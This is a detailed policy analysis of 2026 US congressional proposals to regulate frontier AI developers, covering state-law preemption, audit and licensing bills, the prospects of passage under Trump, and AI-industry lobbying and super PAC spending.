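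The draft would have provided real oversight by making CAISI a separate regulatory agency with $100 million a year and having it license independent verification organizations, which would regularly judge whether a developer's safety measures were adequate. In return, for three years, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate what happens after a company deploys a model.

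Almost nobody liked the trade. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft turned the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. His group was already running ads against preemption in Trahan's home state. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft a disaster that "Big Tech is celebrating". But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft's opponents included industry groups as well as labor and civil society.

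The most careful criticism came from Bullock (2026), who admired the other half of the bill. *Congress Should Do Something* called it the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone had proposed, but argued that passing the bill as written would do more harm than good. Bullock's concern was that the phrase "specifically regulating the development" might cover too many state laws. Trahan's office listed the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, plus a few others on training data and watermarks. Bullock doubted that judges would stop there, because in comparable cases they have looked at what a state law does rather than at what it claims to regulate. For example, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may do.

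A court could throw out a state law that bars chatbots from ever discussing sex with children if the only practical way to comply is to train the model differently. The law appears to regulate deployed products, but the court could treat it as a rule about development. Bullock thought this might put several states' child-safety laws at risk, and worried even more about laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more dangerous and voters probably more alarmed.

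Bullock also predicted that most of the AI safety community and several other opponents would support the bill, or at least stop fighting it, if the sponsors limited preemption to the subjects that the federal law covered.

The sponsors did more or less that on July 23, 2026, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a reworked version of the draft's frontier provisions. Section 9 would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier models, third-party auditing, and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, rules for those who deploy and use AI, protections for minors, or states' own purchasing. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. In exchange, the bill would require audits,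 establish licensed verifiers for the largest developers, and let the Commerce secretary temporarily suspend a dangerous model.

Some critics came to support the bill, as Bullock had expected. The advocacy group Public Knowledge endorsed it. Nat Purser, who had disliked the June draft, called it the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. But the bill did not get a vote. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, and none had reached the floor by September 17.

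After the Democrats won the House, Trahan published a new outline on November 19 that replaces the ceiling with "floor preemption". The federal bill would override state laws that protect people less than it does and leave more protective ones in place, so the states would no longer have to give up anything that their defenders value.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Federal oversight offered in return |
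|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years | None |
| Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 2025 | AI laws with some exemptions, for five years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Audits by licensed verifiers |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frontier transparency, auditing and incident-reporting laws | Audits, licensed verifiers and emergency orders |
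| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the bill | Federal minimum standards |

### One rule or fifty?

In his order, Trump argues that fifty different state regimes are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. He also says that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws regulate business outside the state's borders.

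The complaint about start-ups has some merit for laws on hiring software or chatbots, which can reach thousands of small firms, but very little for frontier safety laws, which apply to only a handful of companies. The transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical because the later states copied the first, and a company that can train a frontier model can afford to send similar documents to three states. The complaint would be much stronger if twenty states each wrote their own audit standards, but that hasn't happened.

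A better case for federal action comes from people who want more oversight. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress rather than the states has to act, because the technology is central to national security and foreign relations. Bullock points out that the Illinois statute requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, which barely exist for frontier AI, and gives no state agency explicit power to write them. A federal agency could write rules on conflicts of interest and take away the license of a firm that broke them. California has since decided to approve verification bodies itself, so states may be able to do more than Bullock suggested. But no state has staff with security clearances who can test whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

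Defenders of state authority mostly point to what states and Congress have each done. Between September 2025 and September 2026, California, New York and Illinois all enacted frontier safety laws, and Congress enacted none. State legislators say they regulate AI because nobody in Washington is doing it. If Congress passed a weak law that barred states from setting stricter rules, then neglected the issue for ten years, roughly as it has online privacy, the country would be stuck with whatever rules seemed adequate in 2026.

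EPIC opposes preemption in general, but its legal argument applies only to the executive branch. Butler says that a president and his agencies cannot wipe out state laws by themselves. That may well be right, but Congress plainly can displace state law when it regulates interstate commerce. Even if EPIC won every case against the executive order, a federal statute could still preempt the state laws.

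A federal floor would give the federal government the capacity that Bullock wants and leave states free to go further, which seems to satisfy both camps. But someone would have to decide what "more protective" means. If Illinois requires a yearly audit of everything a developer has promised, and the federal rule requires continuous assessment of catastrophic risk alone, it isn't clear which law protects people more. A company could have to undergo both audits while lawyers dispute the question. A floor also wouldn't help those who mainly want a single set of rules.

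### Support for oversight, or only the power to block?

On an optimistic reading, the country has been moving toward oversight for eighteen months. In 2025 the supporters of preemption offered nothing in return. A year later one of them, Obernolte, was sponsoring mandatory audits. Each time preemption failed, the next proposal took less away from the states. Some Republicans opposed preemption along with progressives from the start. Republican governors and senators helped defeat the moratorium, and a Republican Congress declined to revive it for a Republican president.

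The other reading is that American government makes legislation easy to block, and this time it blocked preemption. Blackburn could wreck a deal by walking away from it, but passing an audit law requires both chambers and the president to agree on who gets audited, by whom and with what penalties. The parents, unions, broadband advocates and governors who united against the moratorium did not need to agree on any of this, and many of them have no known view on frontier audits.

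The second reading fits 2025 better. The 99 to 1 vote should barely change anyone's estimate of whether Congress will require audits, because senators could vote that way without accepting any regulation. The changes in the bills during 2026 are better evidence for the optimists, though Mythos and that year's incidents, rather than the earlier defeats, may have caused a good part of the change.

Safety advocates also helped block the Great American AI Act, which would have required audits, and they had good reasons. Even with its ceiling, that bill would have counted as level two on the oversight ladder, and the FRONTIER Act would have reached level four. Neither bill had the backing of party leaders, so the resistance probably caused little delay. But whether oversight comes first depends on when a federal law arrives, and a coalition that holds out for a better law can delay one that would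 count as oversight.

The defeats have clearly protected state laws, and Illinois's audits are still due to begin in 2028. They are less clearly helpful to a federal law, because Obernolte's side mainly wanted preemption from the bargain, and Trahan's November outline removes most of it. Democrats can now write the House bill they want, but they still need Republican votes in the Senate and the signature of President Trump, who has asked for a single national standard since 2025. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to push any bill toward light regulation. Trump has even less reason to sign a bill that doesn't limit state laws.

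## Can the Congress that meets in January 2027 pass a binding law?

Any bill the current Congress has not passed dies when its term ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which sits until January 2029, but they have to start from the beginning. Donald Trump will be president throughout, so any bill he vetoes will become law only if two-thirds of both chambers vote to override him.

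### The proposals

Three bills from the last weeks of 2026 would regulate frontier developers directly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a similar structure in all of them. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the bills would preempt stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who tests the models and how much the government decides in advance.

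Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, including internal deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce secretary could stop a release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of the work, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

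Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Beyer said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text and coordinating with the relevant committees.

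Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would do the testing.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on these private bodies, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. Trahan has promised the full text but has so far published only a summary, according to Targeted News Service, so the July version is the best guide to how the bill would work. Its strictest tier covered developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier, who could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic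 risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full written one. The secretary could renew the 90-day order only by making a fresh finding.

According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the verifier would judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This leaves a lot to the verifier's judgment, and a model that promised to cure several cancers might pass with a risk that most people would find alarming. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July text, describes the bill as "a visibility bill at heart", though one with strong enforcement.

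Two other efforts began in the Senate. One is a bill that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control, and developers would have to take part before they could deploy a model.

John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, has been working on a separate bill with Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had released no text by mid-September, when Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) said the bill would build on one that Thune and Klobuchar got through committee in the previous Congress, which relied largely on companies certifying their own compliance. The new bill may be tougher. A draft by Senate negotiators, probably from the same talks, would impose a duty of care on AI firms, create a power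 to block unsafe models and preempt state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model | Effect on state law | Sponsors | Stage, early December 2026 | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary | Floor; states may go further | Two Democrats, one Republican | Discussion draft | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
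| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Federal licensing authority | Stronger state laws survive | One Democrat | Announced in the Senate | After the regulator sets up licensing |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | Commerce secretary, by temporary order in the July version | Floor | One Democrat; the July version had three from each party | Summary published, full text to follow | July version allowed 180 days for the main rules |
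| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | No case-by-case power; developers that skip testing may not deploy | No preemption clause | One Republican, one Democrat | In committee; sponsors sought a vote in September | Testing program due 90 days after enactment |
| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz talks | Undisclosed | Federal government, in the reported draft | Overrides state AI laws, in the reported draft | Two Republicans, one Democrat | No public text | Undisclosed |

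The first four would all count as independent oversight. The FRONTIER Act would reach levels two and four of the oversight ladder, the SAFE AI Act levels three and four, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill level three. The Thune talks would count only if the final text kept the power to block models or added compulsory outside checks. (Members have other ideas too, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, and Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported.)

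### Four hurdles

A bill normally starts in committee, and most never leave it. House leaders sent the July FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. Eleven AI bills did clear House committees that summer, but none had reached the next step, a floor vote, by mid-September.

The November elections matter most at the committee and floor-vote stages, because the majority party chooses committee chairs and decides what the House votes on. Democrats won the House, and Hashim and colleagues write that the party will "retake Congress" in January. Trahan sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries cited her bill as an example of the party's work on AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that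 Ted Lieu, another senior Democrat, has privately asked the party's leaders for a bipartisan select committee on AI. A new committee could settle disputes over which existing committee has jurisdiction over AI, or it could add another step that delays bills.

A Democratic House would very likely pass some frontier AI bill by the end of 2028. Passing one in the Senate would be harder, because most legislation there needs 60 votes to end debate and neither party will have that many senators. A Democratic caucus of 51, for example, would need nine Republicans.

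Reaching nine is possible. On November 20, 2026, the Senate passed a large bill to speed up permits for energy projects, with support from both parties, according to *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, a tracker from the advocacy group More Than Just Parks. Cruz and Klobuchar both voted for it. But that bill gave each side something, since it would help wind and solar farms as well as fossil fuels. On AI, the obvious concession to Republicans was preemption, which the three new House and Senate bills no longer offer.

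Trump could still veto a bill that passes both chambers. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everybody votes. If Democrats held 230 House seats and 51 Senate seats and all voted to override, they would need 60 Republicans in the House and 16 in the Senate to join them. In Trump's first term, Congress overrode one of his ten vetoes.

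A bill also becomes law if the president neither signs nor vetoes it within ten days, not counting Sundays, as long as Congress is still in session. Trump might let a bill become law this way if he disliked it but did not want to fight over it.

### Why 2 percent is the wrong number

Members of Congress introduce well over ten thousand bills each two-year term, and about 2 percent become law under their own number. If the five proposals in the table each had an independent 2 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or just under 10 percent.

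This estimate is poor, though useful as a warning. The five chances are not independent, because all of the bills face the same president and need many of the same senators. If Trump would veto one, he would probably veto most of them, which lowers the combined figure. But the figure may also be too low to begin with, because most of those ten thousand bills never had a serious chance. Members introduce them to please a constituency or start an argument, and few have sponsors from both parties, let alone the Senate Republican leader negotiating the text.

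The 2 percent figure is especially misleading when AI measures pass inside must-pass bills, which fund the government or authorize the military. If leaders copy the text of an AI bill into the annual defense act, the text becomes law, but the original bill still counts as a failure. Congress included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI in the fiscal 2026 defense act, while broader online-safety bills ran into disputes over preemption and enforcement, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Schiff has also tried this route, filing an amendment on AI security risks to the fiscal 2027 defense bill with Republican Jim Banks, according to the Congressional Record on GovInfo.

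But a provision in the defense act can still be removed. A few committee leaders negotiate the final text and tend to drop whatever might keep the bill from passing, as they did with the ban on state AI laws in 2025. It is also much easier for Congress to tell the Pentagon how to test the AI it buys than to put a private company under a regulator. The chance that this Congress passes a binding frontier AI law is well above 2 percent, but probably below half.

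### What would Republican leaders accept?

In September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned of existential risks from AI, Trump called the issue a "hoax". He posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies "can self-police" and that the warnings about human extinction were overstated. Republican leaders in the Senate were less hostile but promised little. Thune called his bill with Klobuchar the "right approach" but questioned whether it would gain support. John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, saw no proposal close to a vote. Cruz said the Commerce Committee was working hard on a session to consider AI bills, and that the question was whether the parties could agree.

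Agreement has to include people like Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on that committee. She was not part of the talks. She wants strong federal standards with independent testing, and opposes preempting state laws if the federal standard is too weak. If the Reuters description is right, the Senate draft has some of what she wants, but it could still lose Democratic votes because it preempts state AI laws.

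Since September, Trump's conduct has changed more than his position on legislation. He signed the Joint Commitment two weeks after the "hoax" post, and his task force has since given companies deadlines for hiring auditors. He would have had little reason to do either if he thought the whole problem was invented. But he still said that AI firms should police themselves, and the accord doesn't require him to sign a law.

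Some other Republicans have moved toward regulating AI. Maloy backed the SAFE AI Act, which is stricter than anything Obernolte had sponsored. Nathaniel Moran of Texas, Lieu's partner on the Kill Switch bill, has argued that Republicans should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. But the party's support for the FRONTIER Act has shrunk. Obernolte and two other Republicans sponsored the July bill, but he had not joined the revised one by early December, although Trahan says they are still talking.

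His absence probably has a lot to do with the loss of preemption. In the July announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, even a Democratic sponsor, Scott Peters, praised the bill for setting uniform standards instead of a fifty-state patchwork.

### The case against a law

The most common objection is that regulation would slow American companies and help China. Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge. Trump wrote that strong regulation could bankrupt American firms, and that China's president had just announced that his government would not obstruct AI.

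None of the bills would impose a moratorium, and their sponsors mainly reply that the rules would reach only the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act's July sponsors said that smaller innovators could go on building without needless paperwork. This is a good answer for audits, because a company that spends $10 billion on AI can afford an auditor and the audit need not delay a product. It is a weaker answer for licensing, because a slow regulator could hold up every release. It is weaker still for the SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities, which are meant to slow developers down when safety requires it. Supporters of those limits have to argue that an American slowdown would do more good than harm, or that other countries would agree to slow down too.

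The Cato Institute worries more about excessive regulation than about regulation itself. Londoño warns that members of the new Congress want "heavy-handed" rules and argues for a light-touch law that addresses the core concerns without sacrificing innovation. That leaves open whether a light-touch law would include a compulsory audit. A law that only required companies to publish their safety plans would be light-touch but wouldn't count as independent oversight.

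Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who retires in January, rejected Trump's "hoax" label but thought that industry should first work out how to regulate itself and that Congress could later codify some of the results. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff replies that Congress already tried leaving technology companies to regulate themselves on social media and foreign interference online, and failed on both. Jacobs said more bluntly that "No industry gets to police itself." Schiff would require by law the independent monitors inside AI companies that some in the industry have suggested.

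Tillis has a point, since regulators need to learn from the industry. But Congress can learn from the Joint Commitment's first audits while members negotiate, and it isn't clear why legislative work should wait for the audits to finish.

A power to stop models could also be abused. An administration might suspend the model of a company whose chief executive had criticized the president. To guard against this, the July FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce secretary to state the grounds for an order and the conditions for lifting it. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. The bill also made this procedure the *only* way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. After the government's improvised use of export controls in June 2026, some companies might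 prefer a regulator that has to follow set rules to more improvisation by the White House. Trump may dislike the bill because those rules would limit his freedom to act.

Congress could also write the wrong rules into law. Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act would adapt as the technology changes. The July FRONTIER Act gave officials express power to raise the thresholds for coverage but not to lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress might have to amend the law to cover them.

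Some of the strongest pressure against a weak bill comes from people who want regulation. In September, a coalition including Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies sent Senate leaders its minimum terms in a letter published by ARI (2026): binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and a floor that lets states go further. The revised FRONTIER Act meets only the last two. ARI also complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The act is the least prescriptive of the three new bills and falls short of these groups' minimum, but Trump may still find it too strict.

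### How it could happen under Trump

The most plausible route is a law that Trump can present as his own. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Hawley argued similarly for his bill with Blumenthal, saying that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that it needed "a little more process". The six companies have already accepted the principle of an outside auditor, which the Joint Commitment promises. Congress could turn that promise into a legal duty, add penalties and call it the president's accord.

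A compromise in Congress could strip independent oversight from a federal bill and leave a law that only requires developers to publish safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most pro-regulatory state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. California's SB 53 passed only after legislators removed its audit requirement.

Alternatively, leaders could attach a frontier AI measure to the defense act for fiscal 2028, which Congress would pass in December 2027 on the usual calendar. Trump would then have to veto the whole act to stop one section. He did that with the act for fiscal 2021, but large majorities in both parties wanted the rest of the bill, and Congress overrode his veto, the only time it has done so. An AI measure would be more likely to survive a veto inside such an act than alone, but Republicans who feared that fight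 could keep it out.

A crisis could also produce the votes. Solender observes that Congress now passes most of its major bipartisan legislation after crises, and cites the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun-safety laws that followed the pandemic and the January 6 attack. Trahan has urged Congress to act "before the next major incident", in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. But for oversight to come first, the crisis could not itself be a major AI incident.

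Drafting is unlikely to delay a law much, since Trahan and Obernolte took only about seven weeks to turn their June draft into the July bill. The table below is based on the assumptions that Congress could enact a stand-alone deal in July 2027 at the earliest, and that a new president with a willing Congress might need until July 2029. It adds each bill's waiting period to these dates, using the July version's timetable for the FRONTIER Act.

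| Route | Earliest plausible enactment | SAFE emergency orders | Hawley–Blumenthal testing program | FRONTIER Act's main rules | Most of SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal that Trump signs or lets pass | July 2027 | July 2027 | October 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Defense act that Trump signs | December 2027 | December 2027 | March 2028 | June 2028 | June 2029 |
| Override of a veto of that act | January 2028 | January 2028 | April 2028 | July 2028 | July 2029 |
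| New president | July 2029 | July 2029 | October 2029 | January 2030 | January 2031 |

The MONITOR Act would bind developers once its licensing system was running, which would very likely take at least several months. The Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz bill has no public timetable, so July 2027 is only the earliest plausible date for any part of it to apply.

Hashim and colleagues regard the 18-month wait as the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. The wait would not change whether oversight or a major incident comes first in the forecast, but it would determine who runs the system. On the fastest schedule in the table, most of the act would take effect in the month Trump leaves office. Until then, the main provision in force would be an emergency power held by his Commerce secretary.

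## Does company lobbying hold oversight back?

AI companies try to shape the law through registered lobbying, election spending and the drafting of bills. Election spending involves the most money and gets the most press. Drafting probably matters more, because small changes to a bill can determine whether outside checks are compulsory.

### Registered lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter how much they spent and which subjects they raised. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology firm. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.62 million in 2025, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

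Specialist AI developers spend less, but their budgets are growing quickly. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, the year it began lobbying (Washington Examiner, *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*). In the second quarter of 2026 alone, it spent $1.97 million and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026). Nvidia spent $1.25 million in the same quarter, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

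Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. That would put the second-quarter total at about $6.1 million, but the three figures above add up to only $4.4 million, so the counts must include different things. The growth rate is probably more reliable than the total.

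The wider technology industry already had a large presence in Washington. Eleven big companies and their trade associations spent $41 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, up 8 percent from a year earlier, according to Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026). Issue One also found that six of the companies paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress.

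These totals show how much access the companies can buy, but not what they ask for. Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying covered export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A lobbyist who wanted compulsory audits and one who wanted to block them could both list "AI safety standards" as their subject. Most of the money may also have gone to issues other than audits, since members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI.

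The three companies' combined lobbying total doesn't measure spending against oversight, because it includes Anthropic, which has pushed Congress for new rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", but Anthropic's lobbying means that can't be right.

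### Two rival election funds

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, as long as it does not coordinate with the candidates it helps. The AI industry has two rival networks of super PACs, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

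Leading the Future's full budget is hard to determine. The network announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The newsletter Citation Needed's spending tracker shows $80.8 million raised by the network's super PACs. Pledges might explain part of the gap, as might donations to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that campaigns against stricter regulation and does not have to name its donors.

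Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself has given $40 million to a related group, Public First Action (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). The company barred any use of its money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). This restriction may not achieve much, because if Anthropic pays for a group's issue campaigns, the group can spend other donors' money on candidates.

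The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic congressional primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

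Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future and lost. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but the winner was another Democrat who favors AI safety. The defeat may have mattered more as a warning to other legislators, who could reasonably conclude that writing a state AI law might make them lose their next election. By the summer, Leading the Future's network had spent about $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans, according to Citation Needed, so nearly all of its attack money had gone against one legislator who wrote such a law. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes punishing such lawmakers as one of the spending's aims.

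After the primaries, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its network had $34 million in cash in late October. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by then. The table shows how the two networks did in several closely watched contests.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
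|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Flint conceded |
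| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | None listed | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado 8th | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

The two networks backed opposite sides in New York and Florida, and the heavier spender lost both times. In South Carolina the money itself became an issue, because Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". (White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the AI spending on Graham lower, at nearly $4.1 million.)

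### Why wins and losses prove so little

Super PACs advertise their win rates, which they can easily inflate by backing favorites. Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake's spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92 percent. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races where it backed the favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If Fairshake had no influence and the competitive races were coin tosses, its candidates would still have won about 83 of those 92 races, or 90 percent.

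White calls the strategy of donating to candidates who are bound to win "back the winners". Such a donation can still buy goodwill or reward a loyal ally, but the candidate's victory is no evidence that the money changed the result. Most of Leading the Future's spending in the general election is on candidates like these.

The defeats are almost as hard to interpret. Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so any fund that backed Republicans in close races was likely to do badly. Donors also tend to send the most money to candidates in trouble, which can make useful spending look useless. The headline figure of $250 million in White's articles combines AI and crypto money. More than $64 million of it was crypto money in a single Ohio race, and only $79 million came from AI super PACs.

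People who think the money works can point to crypto. According to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the crypto super PAC Fairshake put $200 million into the 2024 elections, and a major law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency, followed. Crypto had a friendly president, though, so the law might have passed without the money. The comparison with AI is also imperfect because voters had little reason to care about stablecoins, while many have strong feelings about AI.

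Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. That seems right if the aim was to win contested seats, but opponents of oversight don't need to win many seats, because a bill fails unless Congress passes it. They gain whenever a member of Congress decides that AI is not worth a fight, and election results don't show how often this happens. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, enough to threaten several more candidates in 2028.

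### From a moratorium to a federal veto

In 2025 Meta and Microsoft lobbied for the moratorium on state AI laws, which included no federal rules to replace them. The two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, now take a different public position. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

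Anthropic had also been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on October 16. Stanciuc reported that safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The July FRONTIER Act, the obvious comparison, provides for licensed verifiers and allows a model to be suspended before any court hearing. Anthropic's draft let evaluators work without a license and required the government to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent before blocking a model. If officials found that a model was helping somebody make a pathogen, they might spend the most important days preparing a legal case.

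The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

A month later, Amodei asked for much more in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. The plan is closer to the SAFE AI Act than to Anthropic's October draft and would reach level four of the oversight ladder.

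However, Amodei's essay doesn't bind Anthropic's lobbyists. If the company's rewritten bill lets officials act before going to court, Anthropic will have adopted his position. If the bill keeps the October wording, members of Congress will have good reason to discount the essay.

The other companies' positions are less clear. Google, Meta and Nvidia have signed the Joint Commitment, and Hassabis supports a slowdown, but neither fact commits the companies to any bill. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so audits would fall mostly on its customers. A rule that slowed training could reduce its sales, so it has more reason to oppose Amodei's plan than the FRONTIER Act. Andreessen Horowitz's founders have opposed strict rules most clearly, backing that position with $50 million of their own money.

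OpenAI is in the most awkward position because it asks for mandatory requirements while its president, Greg Brockman, is among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation. Brockman and his wife gave as individuals, and mandatory requirements can be light. But a senator who hears from both OpenAI's lobbyists and Leading the Future could still be unsure which to believe.

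### Do the companies want rules, or weak rules?

One explanation for the shift is that state laws have started to worry the companies, which would prefer a weak federal law that overrides those laws. Leading the Future's program fits this explanation well, since the group openly wants a single set of light rules. The preemption clause in Anthropic's October draft also fits.

Amodei's November plan does not hold oversight back. It would give the federal government a veto over companies' training runs, which is much stricter than even Illinois's audit law, and no company would ask for that to escape the Illinois law.

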